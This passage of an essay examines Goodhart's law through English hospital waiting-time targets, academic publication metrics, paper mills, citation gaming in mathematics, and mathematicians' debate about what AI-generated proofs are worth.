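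In March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for planned admission to hospital, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, where waits had generally not improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in English emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004.

Ambulance services provide an especially clean comparison, because the star ratings changed the consequences of missing their target but not the measure or the target level. Since 1996, ambulances had been supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some services managed only 40%. Within a year of the target counting towards the star rating, even the worst service managed nearly 70%.

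Bevan and Hood then looked for gaming and found a good deal of it. A third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some records showed a spike of calls at just under eight minutes. Services could also choose which calls to class as life-threatening, and the proportion ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some emergency departments left patients in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others drafted in extra staff or cancelled operations while officials were measuring. Hospitals also had to move patients from a trolley to a bed within 12 hours, and some met this target by putting the trolleys in a hallway and calling them beds.

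The worst case was a hospital that met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and this is probably an underestimate.

Bevan and Hood also describe a more cautious form of gaming that Soviet factory managers practised. If planners base next year's target on this year's output, a manager who does very well will face a harder one, so a wise director "fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent". English ambulance services likewise aimed to reach their 75% target but not go far beyond it.

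Nobody audited the official figures systematically, so Bevan and Hood couldn't tell how much of the improvement was genuine. Their best evidence was a survey of patients, which served as a check on the official figures. Officially, 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. The official figure clearly overstated hospitals' performance. But the survey figure had been 69% two years earlier, so patients had noticed an improvement too.

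Later opinions of the policy have been more favourable. A summary by LSE, the university where Bevan worked, quotes the health writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that the combination of targets and threats had reduced waiting in England.

### Why a crude target could save lives

Shorter waits are worth having only if they don't make care worse. A medical student described how a patient's name would light up on the computer after three hours, and how managers would then appear, caring only about getting the patient out. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) tested whether this rush harmed anyone.

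Gruber and colleagues estimated the effect of the four-hour target from the times at which patients left emergency departments, because England had no systematic data on waits from before 2004 and the target covered the whole country, leaving no comparison group. Without a target, the number of patients leaving should change smoothly from one minute to the next. In England, a huge spike of patients left just before four hours, and unusually few left just after. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the patients who left before three hours or after 400 minutes, and used it to estimate when everyone else would have left without the target. The extra patients in the spike are the ones whom staff had hurried.

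Gruber and colleagues estimated the effect on deaths in a similar way. Patients who wait longest tend to be sicker, so moving them into the group that leaves before four hours changes that group's death rate, even if leaving sooner doesn't improve their health. After allowing for this, they found that the target reduced deaths within 30 days by 14%, or about four for every 1,000 patients. After a year the reduction was 3%. The version they published in 2023 also reports the 14% reduction.

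Doctors did distort their decisions to meet the target. They ordered slightly more tests, and they admitted 12% more of the affected patients to hospital. The extra admissions seem to have been a way to end the recorded wait, since treatment on the wards did not measurably increase. But hospitals received payment for them, and total costs rose by about 5%. If the benefit lasted only a year, the policy cost about $43,000 for each year of life it saved, roughly the upper limit of what Britain's health service normally accepts.

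The lives saved could have come from the shorter waits or from the extra admissions, but two comparisons by Gruber and colleagues point to the shorter waits. First, the target cut waits most for patients with the most dangerous conditions, and their deaths fell most, although the target didn't raise their admissions more than anyone else's. Second, on days when the wards were full, doctors could admit fewer extra patients, but waits and deaths fell about as much as on other days.

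There is other evidence that long waits are dangerous. A study of more than five million English patients between 2016 and 2018, reported by the trade publication HealthExec, found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after arrival. This is only a correlation, and hospitals with long waits may have other problems.

The study by Gruber and colleagues depends mainly on staff having hurried patients more or less at random. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories than those who stayed beyond four hours, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. The method also depends on the target having had no effect on patients who left within three hours. If staff neglected those patients to meet the target, the harm wouldn't appear in the results, though several checks found no sign of this.

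Bevan and Hood had listed the peak at four hours as evidence of gaming, yet the estimate of lives saved comes from the same peak. A suspicious pattern in the figures shows that people are responding to the target, but their response may still serve the goal. Here the proxy, waiting time, directly affected the goal, survival. A very sick patient who gets a diagnosis an hour earlier has a better chance of living, whatever the doctor's reason for hurrying. This is close to joint production, and it holds even if there is no medical reason to set the target at exactly four hours. The target could help because emergency departments had been letting people wait too long.

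Waiting-time targets may not always have the same effect. One hospital gave eye patients earlier first appointments, which was good for those patients, but it did so by taking appointments from others who needed them more.

### Paying universities for papers

Universities have had similar reforms, but the evidence on their effects is much weaker because nobody has a measure of good research as clear as a death rate.

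In the 1990s Australia began distributing some university funding based on the number of publications. The worry was that academics would publish more papers of less value, and researchers still disagree about whether that happened.

Australia applied its formula to all its universities, so there is no proper comparison group within the country. Citations, the usual measure of quality, are also only a proxy for it. The case is therefore too uncertain to count for or against Goodhart's law.

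Italy used similar figures to judge individual academics. A reform that took effect in 2012 required them to obtain a national qualification before promotion to a professorship. In most of the sciences, candidates had to pass thresholds based on their papers, their citations and a version of the h-index. Such thresholds give candidates a reason to cite their own papers more often, which is easy to do. But a rise in self-citation would not by itself prove gaming, because citing your own earlier work is often legitimate and authors who publish more have more of it to cite.

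Many Chinese universities paid cash for each paper published in an internationally indexed journal. A bonus can lead researchers to submit a paper sooner, but it can't quickly improve their ability as scientists. Large rewards also create a market for fraudulent papers.

### Dropping the count

In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying cash for papers and to stop using paper counts as a direct basis for hiring and promotion. Committees were to judge a small number of each researcher's best works instead. The effect of these changes is hard to know because the pandemic disrupted research in the same months, while national spending on science and the number of Chinese papers both kept growing. A university can also drop an official bonus while its promotion committees keep counting papers.

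In other countries, institutions have mostly dropped counts voluntarily. Since 2013, the San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA) has asked its signatories not to judge individual articles or researchers by a journal's impact factor. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) grew out of a 2022 European agreement whose signatories promise to rely mainly on expert judgement and use numbers only to support it. Several funders now ask for a *narrative CV*, in which applicants describe their contributions in prose instead of listing publications.

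Evaluations of narrative CVs have mostly been surveys of applicants' and reviewers' opinions. These can reveal practical problems, such as how long the CVs take to write, but can't show whether panels now choose better research. Testing that would require two panels to judge the same applicants, one with publication counts and one without, and then years of tracking what the winners produce. The institutions that sign agreements to rely less on counts are also likely to be those that already cared least about them. Expert judgement has its own proxies, such as confident writing or a famous laboratory, which may sway a reviewer in ways nobody can measure.

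### Which targets produced real gains

The cases differ most in what people found it easiest to do when the pressure came.

| Case | Easy way to raise the figure | What independent evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Texan schools in danger of the lowest rating | Teach a large number of weak pupils | More degrees and higher earnings |
| Texan schools close to a high rating | Reclassify a few weak pupils | Fewer degrees and lower earnings |
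| Chicago primary schools | Practise the skills on the city's test | No comparable gain on the state's test |
| English emergency departments | See patients sooner, or admit them | Fewer deaths |
| English ambulance services | Drive faster, reclassify calls or alter times | Nothing on patients' health |

Real gains came where the shortcut was unavailable or was itself useful. Schools where more than 40% of a year group had failed eighth-grade maths couldn't reclassify all those pupils, and patients who were rushed through still saw a doctor sooner. Gains also came where performance had been poor. The threat of a poor rating helped Texan schools that were failing many of their pupils, while the promise of a better rating led decent schools to harm some of their pupils. The trial in Andhra Pradesh fits this pattern, since many teachers there were absent or not teaching.

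Gaming was worst where the people under pressure also controlled the records, as when ambulance services logged their own times and teachers handled their own pupils' answer sheets. It was also common where a small change could move someone across a fixed threshold. These conditions often occurred together, and five cases are too few to separate their effects.

Paying or promoting academics by their number of papers does poorly on most of these points. Academics decide how to divide their work into papers and whom to cite, and a promotion threshold gives them a fixed target. Whether they also have a useful shortcut depends on how much they learn from writing one more paper.

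## What the publication record shows

Databases of academic papers cover more than a century of research, so researchers can see how publishing changed as universities came to rely on counts. They can measure trends, such as longer author lists, and correlations, such as whether highly cited scientists also win prizes. Causes are much harder to establish because online search, larger teams and the growth of universities all changed publishing over the same decades. These studies also mostly compare one proxy with another, rather than with understanding.

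### More papers, authors and citations

*Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2018) analysed more than 120 million papers. Annual output rose from about 174,000 papers in 1950 to over 7 million in 2014. On average, papers became shorter, with more authors, references and self-citations. In the journal *Cell*, about 80% of the papers from 2016 had at least one author who had published there before, compared with less than 40% in 1980.

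Fire and Guestrin conclude that Goodhart's law is at work. Researchers who wanted to raise their counts would write shorter papers with more co-authors. But research that needs more kinds of expertise also leads to longer author lists, which could explain much of the change at *Cell*. For example, if one scientist in five has published in a journal before, the chance that a random team includes such a person is 49% for a team of three and 79% for a team of seven.

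Inflation doesn't necessarily make a measure less accurate. If everyone's citations doubled, the ranking of researchers would stay the same. Finding out whether citation counts have become a worse guide to quality requires a second measure to compare them with.

### The h-index and scientific awards

Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, took 1,000 of the most highly cited researchers in each of four fields (biology, computer science, economics and physics) and compared their ranking by h-index with their ranking by number of awards. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put everyone in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

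In physics, the correlation (tau) between h-index and awards stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010, then fell to 0.00 by 2019. The average across all four fields fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019. The h-index was only a moderate guide to who won awards even when the correlation was highest.

Koltun and Hafner link the decline to longer author lists. Large physics collaborations name every member on every paper, and the highly cited physicists in the sample had an average of 952 co-authors per paper in 2019, up from 121 in 2004. A version of the index called *h-frac* divides each paper's citations equally among its authors before the score is calculated. A physicist who was among 1,000 authors on each of 100 papers, with 200 citations per paper, would have an h-index of 100 but an h-frac of 0, because their share would be 0.2 citations per paper. A physicist with 20 papers, each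 with one co-author and 60 citations, would have a share of 30 citations per paper and score 20 on both measures. The average agreement between h-frac and awards was 0.28 in 1989 and 0.32 in 2019.

The h-index also became a worse guide to who receives awards when Koltun and Hafner left out everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, so giant collaborations can't be the whole explanation. The finding is limited by a sample of only highly cited people, because a measure can separate top scorers badly and still work well across a whole profession. Awards are also a proxy, and three-quarters of the sample had none.

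The h-index clearly became a worse guide to awards, but this is a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense only if optimisation caused the decline. The timing is consistent with that, since the h-index dates from 2005 and the decline in physics came after 2010. But a collaboration that needs hundreds of people to run a detector has good reason to name them all, whatever the effect on their h-indexes. It's also unclear whether h-frac would remain a good guide to awards if it became a target. If hiring committees adopted it, senior researchers would gain by leaving junior colleagues off their papers.

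### The dispute over disruption

If publication counts push researchers towards safe, quick papers, one would expect a smaller share of papers to change their fields. Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported such a decline in *Nature* in 2023, based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They used the *CD index*, which runs from −1 for work that consolidates earlier research to 1 for work that disrupts it:

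CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

A paper's disruption index is (F − B)/(F + B + R), where F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. The calculation usually covers the five years after publication. If F is 6, B is 2 and R is 12, the paper scores 0.2. The assumption is that people stop citing older work once a paper has replaced it.

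A paper with no references has a B and an R of zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found about 970,000 papers with a score of 1 in the original data. A bug in plotting software had hidden these papers in the published charts, but they still counted towards the averages. In a similar open database, 97% of the papers that scored 1 had no recorded references. Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of the papers without recorded references and found that 93 did have some. They concluded that the average score had fallen because record-keeping had improved. When they removed the papers that scored 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared, and the decline for patents became much smaller.

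*Nature* published this critique in August 2026, almost three years after its authors submitted it, according to Vrije Universiteit Brussel, where most of them work. By then the title claimed only that such errors "can partially drive" the decline.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that the problem lay in the critics' open database. A fifth of the sample was not research. It included millions of editorials and obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, which have no references. Of the 100 papers the critics looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database behind the original result, and 45 of those had their references recorded correctly there. Park and colleagues add that some founding papers, such as the one that introduced holography, did cite nothing.

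They also repeated the analysis on the critics' data after excluding papers that had no references. Average disruptiveness still fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010, so missing references probably explain some of the decline but not all of it.

Longer reference lists are harder to rule out as a cause. The more references a paper has, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one of them. This moves papers from F to B and increases R, so scores fall even if research hasn't changed. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) makes this case. The Economist reports that Alexander Petersen and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

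*Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of the question, most of which report a decline. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, calls such studies independent, but many use the same index and overlapping databases, and Park, Leahey and Funk are among the list's authors. Studies that don't use citations are more persuasive. One examined the text of American patents and found that their average disruptive potential had dropped to about a quarter of its peak by 2010.

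A more basic objection is that the index may not measure innovation. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, used another team's data to rank countries by their share of disruptive papers. Iraq came first with 57.5% and Nigeria second with 56%, while China had 26.9%. Most of the countries near the top had small or poorly funded research systems. Researchers there may just cite local work instead of the usual international references. A paper also needs very few citations to count as disruptive. If two later papers cite it but none of its references, and a third cites both, it scores 0.33.

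Even if the decline is real, publication targets are unlikely to be the main cause, because the steepest part came between 1945 and 1990, before the h-index existed. The decline also doesn't mean breakthroughs have become rarer. In one study listed by Wu and colleagues, covering 41 million papers, the share with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, but the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If that is right, scientists now publish many more papers a year for roughly the same number of breakthroughs, so the number of papers is a poor guide to progress.

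### Paper mills

A *paper mill* is a business that mass-produces poor or fabricated papers and sells them to researchers who need publications. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2025) describes how mills, brokers and some journal editors work together.

Richardson (2025), the study's lead author, summarised its findings in the blog post *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*. According to the post, some editors at the journal *PLOS One* handled one another's submissions. An Indian company advertised a list of journals in which it could guarantee publication for a fee. When a database dropped one of these journals, the company soon replaced it with another. Five journals from the list had together published more than 20,000 articles, most of them well outside the journals' stated subjects.

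The number of papers suspected of coming from paper mills doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of all papers doubled every 15 years. Richardson estimates that journals will retract only about one in four paper-mill papers. The main databases each remove fewer than 100 journals a year, though one of them, Web of Science, ranks more than 22,000 journals.

These growth figures come from papers that experts had already flagged, so part of the increase may reflect more people looking for such papers. The New York Times (2025) reports the researchers' estimate that the true number of mill papers may be 100 times the number they identified, though this estimate is necessarily very uncertain. But better detection probably doesn't explain all of the increase. Across closely related fields in RNA biology, journals issued corrections at similar rates but retractions at very different ones, which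 suggests that mills prefer some fields to others.

Paper mills are perhaps the clearest evidence in the publication record that paper counts have become a target. Few people would pay to put their name on a fabricated paper unless an employer or a university was counting papers.

### Fraud in mathematics

Mathematicians rarely have experimental data to fabricate, and fraud in the field mostly involves citations. In November 2023 Clarivate, the company that calculates journal impact factors, excluded mathematics from its annual list of highly cited researchers. Clarivate explained that the field is more vulnerable to manipulation because mathematicians publish and cite relatively little, so small increases can distort the results.

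Two international mathematical unions then set up a working group on fraud. Its report, *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), by Agricola, Heller and colleagues, examines the 89 mathematicians on the 2019 list. Eleven named China Medical University in Taiwan as their main employer, more than any other institution, though it has no mathematics programme. None of the 89 worked mainly in geometry or algebra. Only five had won any of 29 major mathematics prizes, and seven had retracted papers, mostly for plagiarism, duplication or suspected use of paper mills.

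| Group (median) | References that cite the author's own work | Citations received from the author's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians on Clarivate's list | 15.6% | 12.9% |
| 1,000 most cited mathematicians, by a mathematical database | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Prizewinners since 2000 | 7.9% | 0.2% |

Agricola and colleagues conclude that, with few exceptions, the list is useless for finding good mathematics, but their figures don't quite establish that. Five prizewinners out of 89 is a much higher proportion than in the profession as a whole, and some areas may be missing because people in them cite less. Self-citation can't explain the list, since about 87% of a typical listed mathematician's citations came from papers by other people. A group that agreed to cite one another could produce this pattern without showing up in the self-citation figures.

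Universities also benefit from the list, because the Shanghai ranking counts highly cited researchers. China Medical University was in the world's top 300 in 2022 but only in the top 500 by 2024, after Clarivate had dropped mathematics. Agricola and colleagues also cite reports that some Saudi universities paid Spanish scientists to falsely name the universities as their main employer.

Clarivate returned mathematics to its Highly Cited Researchers list in November 2025, naming 60 people in the category (Igor Podlubny, *Clarivate returned Mathematics to the list of Highly Cited Researchers (HCR), but…*). David Pendlebury, the company's head of research analysis, told Retraction Watch that one topic had come to dominate the category, with "all the markings of people gaming" (*Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers*).

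The working group's recommendations, *How to Fight Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences* (2025), ask committees to read researchers' best papers instead of using citation figures, and ask universities not to require a set number of papers for a doctorate. The London Mathematical Society's *IMU issues report on fraudulent publishing in mathematics* notes that the IMU report is inconsistent in criticizing Clarivate's impact factor but not the Mathematical Citation Quotient, which uses the same calculation as one of Clarivate's measures.

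### Language models and the number of papers

*The Measurement Trap*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, argues that measures of research often work because writing a paper forces mathematicians to finish their proofs and explain them clearly. This joint production of papers and finished, clear proofs may weaken when a language model does the writing.

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), first published in *Science* in December 2025, covers 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Researchers who started drafting with language models then produced 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background. The use of language models also reversed the relationship between complex writing and quality. Elaborate prose now often accompanies weak research, so reviewers who treated sophisticated writing as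 a sign of careful work have lost a useful proxy.

The relationship could have broken without anyone intending to deceive, because many researchers write in a second language and only want help with their English. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models reshape the language of science*, analysed 21.36 million abstracts and found that in 2024 vocabulary became sharply more complex while sentence structure became simpler. The change was larger among authors in countries where English is not the native language.

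AI may also affect which subjects people study. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in January 2026, covers older machine-learning methods as well as language models. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations and became team leaders 1.37 years earlier. But as a group they covered a narrower range of topics. If AI caused both effects, each scientist would have reason to adopt it even if science as a whole explored less. The study can't establish that AI was the cause, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been the first to use it.

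Other evidence is less worrying. In the *Science* study, researchers who adopted language models cited a wider range of work, including more books and less-cited papers. People can read more widely while studying a narrower set of topics, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) bases its conclusion on a search for changes in topic diversity and paper structure across about 2.5 million full texts, including mathematics. But its data end in 2025, before AI systems began to solve major open problems.

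The surge in papers is easiest to see in health research based on open datasets such as NHANES, an American survey of health and nutrition. Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, found large numbers of papers that relate a single factor to a single disease and ignore everything else that might matter. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, report that such papers averaged four a year from 2014 to 2021, but that 190 appeared between January and early October 2024.

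A dataset like this can supply a huge number of papers. Pairing 100 possible causes with 50 diseases gives 5,000 combinations. Even if none of the links were real, about 250 would pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance. Someone could publish only those 250 without inventing any data, and each paper might look sound by itself. Suchak and colleagues found that many of the papers they examined did not correct for testing so many possibilities.

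The problem has since spread beyond NHANES. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) describes how Spick and colleagues used trends from before 2023 to forecast the number of papers from 36 health datasets, then compared the forecasts with the actual numbers. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* reports that, for nine datasets, the number of papers exceeded the forecast by more than chance would explain and there were signs of papers written to a template. The number of papers using NHANES rose above its earlier trend in 2023, and other datasets followed in 2024 and 2025. Language models may have contributed to the increase, but its timing varied so much between datasets that paper mills and other authors may have been discovering them one by one.

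Two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, responded by refusing papers based only on NHANES. This will also exclude some honest work, and authors can move to another dataset.

### Accepting papers before the results

*Registered reports* change what journals reward. Researchers submit their question and methods for review before collecting data. If reviewers approve the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. The researchers then don't need to search their data for a positive finding or abandon a study that didn't produce one.

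In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. The figure for ordinary papers is too high to be believable. If studies detect true effects 80% of the time, only 80% of results would be positive even if every hypothesis were correct.

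The comparison wasn't randomised, so the format may not account for the whole difference. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, sometimes because people doubted the original finding, and researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas. Registered reports also don't stop researchers from inflating their paper counts, since a university that rewards each publication would still reward splitting one study into two registered reports.

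## What mathematicians say a theorem is worth

The main evidence about mathematical understanding is what mathematicians say about it, and they are not neutral. Most of the essays below date from 2026, when machines had begun to solve the kind of problem mathematicians build careers on. But one of the essays, which several of the others quote, is more than thirty years old.

### Thurston's two fields

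William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, rejected the assumption that progress in mathematics consists of proving theorems. He wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians have no "abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs" to meet, and that they succeed if people come to think more clearly about mathematics.

The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and the proof caused much controversy. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the proof was correct. In his view, mathematicians already knew that the theorem was true but still wanted a proof that people could understand.

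Thurston's most telling evidence comes from his own career. As a young man he worked on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students to avoid it because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought interesting questions remained, and blamed the departures on his papers, which assumed background that few readers had, and on the shortage of theorems for which anyone else could earn credit. He thought that by 1994 few mathematicians understood foliations as well as the experts had when he worked on them.

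When he later studied three-dimensional spaces, he did the opposite. He sent about 1,200 people notes explaining how he thought, and was slow to publish theorems he already knew how to prove. Other mathematicians found their own proofs and built new concepts, and the field thrived.

This is only one man's account of two fields, and he was more famous by the time he entered the second. Still, one person working without a machine apparently drove people away from foliations by proving theorems faster than his colleagues could absorb them.

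Thurston concluded that the emphasis on credit for theorems slows mathematics down. He compared mathematics to soccer, where a match may have only one or two goals but nobody judges players solely by whether they score. He still wanted proofs to be more careful, and he accepted that people sometimes need a theorem only to cite and rely on.

### Why theorems earned the credit

David Bessis, who left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company, offered an explanation in *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026) for why mathematicians rewarded theorems if their goal was understanding. He argues that most of the value in mathematics lies in concepts and definitions, but that mathematicians follow an unwritten "honor code" that gives the credit to theorems. Under this code, definitions get no credit, explaining other people's work counts against you, and the best jobs go to whoever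 proved the hardest theorems.

David Bessis's example is his own best-known result. In a preprint that he never submitted to a journal, he introduced a new concept, Definition 9.3. The hard part was sensing that a certain kind of theorem should exist and finding the language for it. Once he had the definitions, the proof took a few pages. He then used Definition 9.3 in another paper to prove the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem about the shape of certain spaces. That proof permanently raised his standing. Bessis calls himself, as the solver of the conjecture, a "social parasite" on the much better mathematician he was when he wrote the definition.

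In his view, the code lasted because it worked. A hiring committee can agree on whether somebody has proved a theorem much more easily than on whether a definition is deep, so rewarding theorems limited favouritism. It also rewarded concepts indirectly, because people could usually prove hard theorems only by first building new concepts. This joint production of theorems and concepts made a solved conjecture good evidence of a new idea.

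AI weakens that evidence because it can find proofs in other ways. Bessis later discovered that his concept was essentially the same as a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. A mathematician reads perhaps a few hundred papers in a career, out of millions. A language model trained on far more of them might have found the match and solved the conjecture before Bessis understood where his idea was leading. He calls these unnoticed connections the "Overhang" and expects there to be a gigantic number of them, but nobody has measured it.

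The example also shows that theorems do more than bring in credit, because proving the conjecture showed that Definition 9.3 was worth having. Bessis quotes the Fields medallist Peter Scholze, who cares most about definitions but says that nobody can find the right ones by pure thought. Mathematicians need problems that can't be solved without a new concept. If machines solve those problems first, people may lose one of their main ways of finding good definitions.

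The honor code may be weaker than Bessis claims. A mathematics professor who commented on the essay said that the colleagues he meets don't seem to follow it, and care more about what someone brings to their intellectual community. But Avigad (2026), who works on formal proof, describes a similar bias in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* Young mathematicians who develop new computational methods, Avigad says, often have to publish in computer science, and those publications count for nothing when they apply for mathematics jobs. Many have left for AI companies.

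### From a proof to shared knowledge

At a Stanford symposium in May 2026, the Fields medallist Terence Tao divided the work on a proof into three stages: generation, verification and digestion. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, a student's account of the event, Panidapu explains that AI can speed up the first two because both aim to settle whether something is true. Digestion, which Tao called "subjective and human-paced", means turning the proof into ideas that people understand and can reuse. "Proof indigestion" results when proofs arrive faster than mathematicians can absorb them.

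In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expands the three stages to five. He starts with the simplest goal for problem solving and revises it each time he finds a way to meet it without achieving what mathematicians want.

| Goal | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|
| Solve as many open problems as possible | Many of the solutions are wrong |
| Also verify the solutions | Nobody can explain some of the correct proofs |
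| Also explain them clearly | Other mathematicians don't take up the ideas |
| Also have mathematicians digest and accept them | The results never become part of the standard theory |
| Also build them into textbooks and reference works | Tao leaves open whether this version is final |

Tao says mathematicians used to make progress on their various goals together, so they could use one or two as proxies for the rest. He cites Goodhart's law to explain why this may stop. Part of the problem is already visible on a website that collects the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, and in a substantial number of cases no expert has volunteered to vouch for them. Several people who submitted proofs said they weren't qualified to check them.

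Tao repeatedly revises an incomplete proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggested doing, so Neth's objection applies here too. People counted theorems to avoid making certain judgments, and the later stages require them to make those judgments.

Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that an impenetrable solution is "barely progress at all", because understanding can't be separated from usefulness. People who lack understanding don't know what to ask, he says, so the question an outsider brings to a mathematician is probably not the one whose answer would help most.

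Cohn's example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, as Cohn assumes for the sake of argument, other mathematicians have not fully understood it, and it has had little of the impact one would hope for. But the example doesn't cleanly test Cohn's claim, because mathematicians who can't follow a proof also can't tell whether it is correct, and this alone would stop them from using the result. A formal proof of the conjecture would remove that doubt, and people could then cite the theorem whether or not they understood the proof.

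### What it means to understand a proof

These arguments need an account of understanding that is more precise than a feeling of insight. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, starts from a theorem with two proofs. If two numbers are each the sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 4² + 7². One proof takes x = a² + b² and y = c² + d² and uses school algebra to show that

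xy = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out the brackets, but the result still looks like a coincidence. The other proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is a square root of −1. The *norm* of a + bi is a² + b², so the sums of two squares are exactly the norms. Replacing i with −i throughout leaves the arithmetic of these numbers unchanged, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. The product of two sums of two squares is therefore a norm, and so a sum of two squares.

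Both proofs are correct, and together they add only one theorem to the count. Yet mathematicians value the second more, and they often publish new proofs of theorems they already know to be true. That would make little sense if they wanted only to establish more truths.

Avigad proposes that understanding consists of abilities to reason. Somebody who understands a proof can justify its steps, see how a person might have found it, and find others like it. This suggests testing students' understanding by asking whether the product of two numbers of the form a² + 2b², such as 3 = 1² + 2 × 1² and 11 = 3² + 2 × 1², has the same form. A student who has only checked the algebra may not know, but one who understands the second proof can replace i with a square root of −2 and see that it must, as with 3 × 11 = 33 = 1² + 2 × 4².

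A machine could also understand mathematics on this account, because Avigad sets aside whether the abilities belong to a student, a research community or a neural network. This is a problem for Cohn's argument. If a theorem is useful only when someone can adapt it and work out what to ask next, an AI system might do both for a scientist who understood very little. The argument would then show only that someone or something has to understand the theorem, not necessarily a person.

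*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) maintains that people would still need to understand mathematics even if AI could discover, prove and explain it. Bessis expects machines eventually to surpass people at every part of mathematics, including building concepts, but thinks people will still want to make sense of the world. Both views give reasons to value human understanding for its own sake. Avigad adds a practical worry for the profession, that mathematics will lose much of its legitimacy and appeal if scientists and engineers turn to AI for guidance and stop using mathematics to understand what they are doing. However, relying on AI in this way would be a loss for science and engineering only if the AI's guidance were worse.

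### The case for the theorem itself

The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement was true. He thought it would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. Weatherall and Wolfson discuss this thought experiment in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) and conclude that generating correct proofs is not, by itself, a contribution to mathematics. They argue that some failed proofs have been exceptionally valuable for what mathematicians learned from them.

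An engineer or a physicist might be delighted to have Rav's oracle. Thomas Hales, who proved the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres, gives a reason to take that reaction seriously. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". If reliability is part of the goal, a correct theorem is valuable in itself, even when a machine produces it and nobody understands the proof, because others can still build on it. Thurston accepted a version of this point when he said that people sometimes need a result only to rely on it.

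Even when every theorem is correct, a theorem count is a poor measure of value to science. A thousand theorems that nobody ever uses support no science, but the count gives each of them the same weight as a theorem that engineers use every day.

The Oxford mathematician András Juhász thinks his colleagues are confusing their own worries with the purpose of research. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits that he also fears for his job, but he argues that mathematics should increase public knowledge and understanding, not give researchers a rewarding journey. If AI could find a cure for cancer within weeks, he says, nobody would accept cancer researchers' objection that what really mattered was the understanding they gained from experiments. He compares them to a coachman who, threatened by the first cars, insists that travel was always about the scenery.

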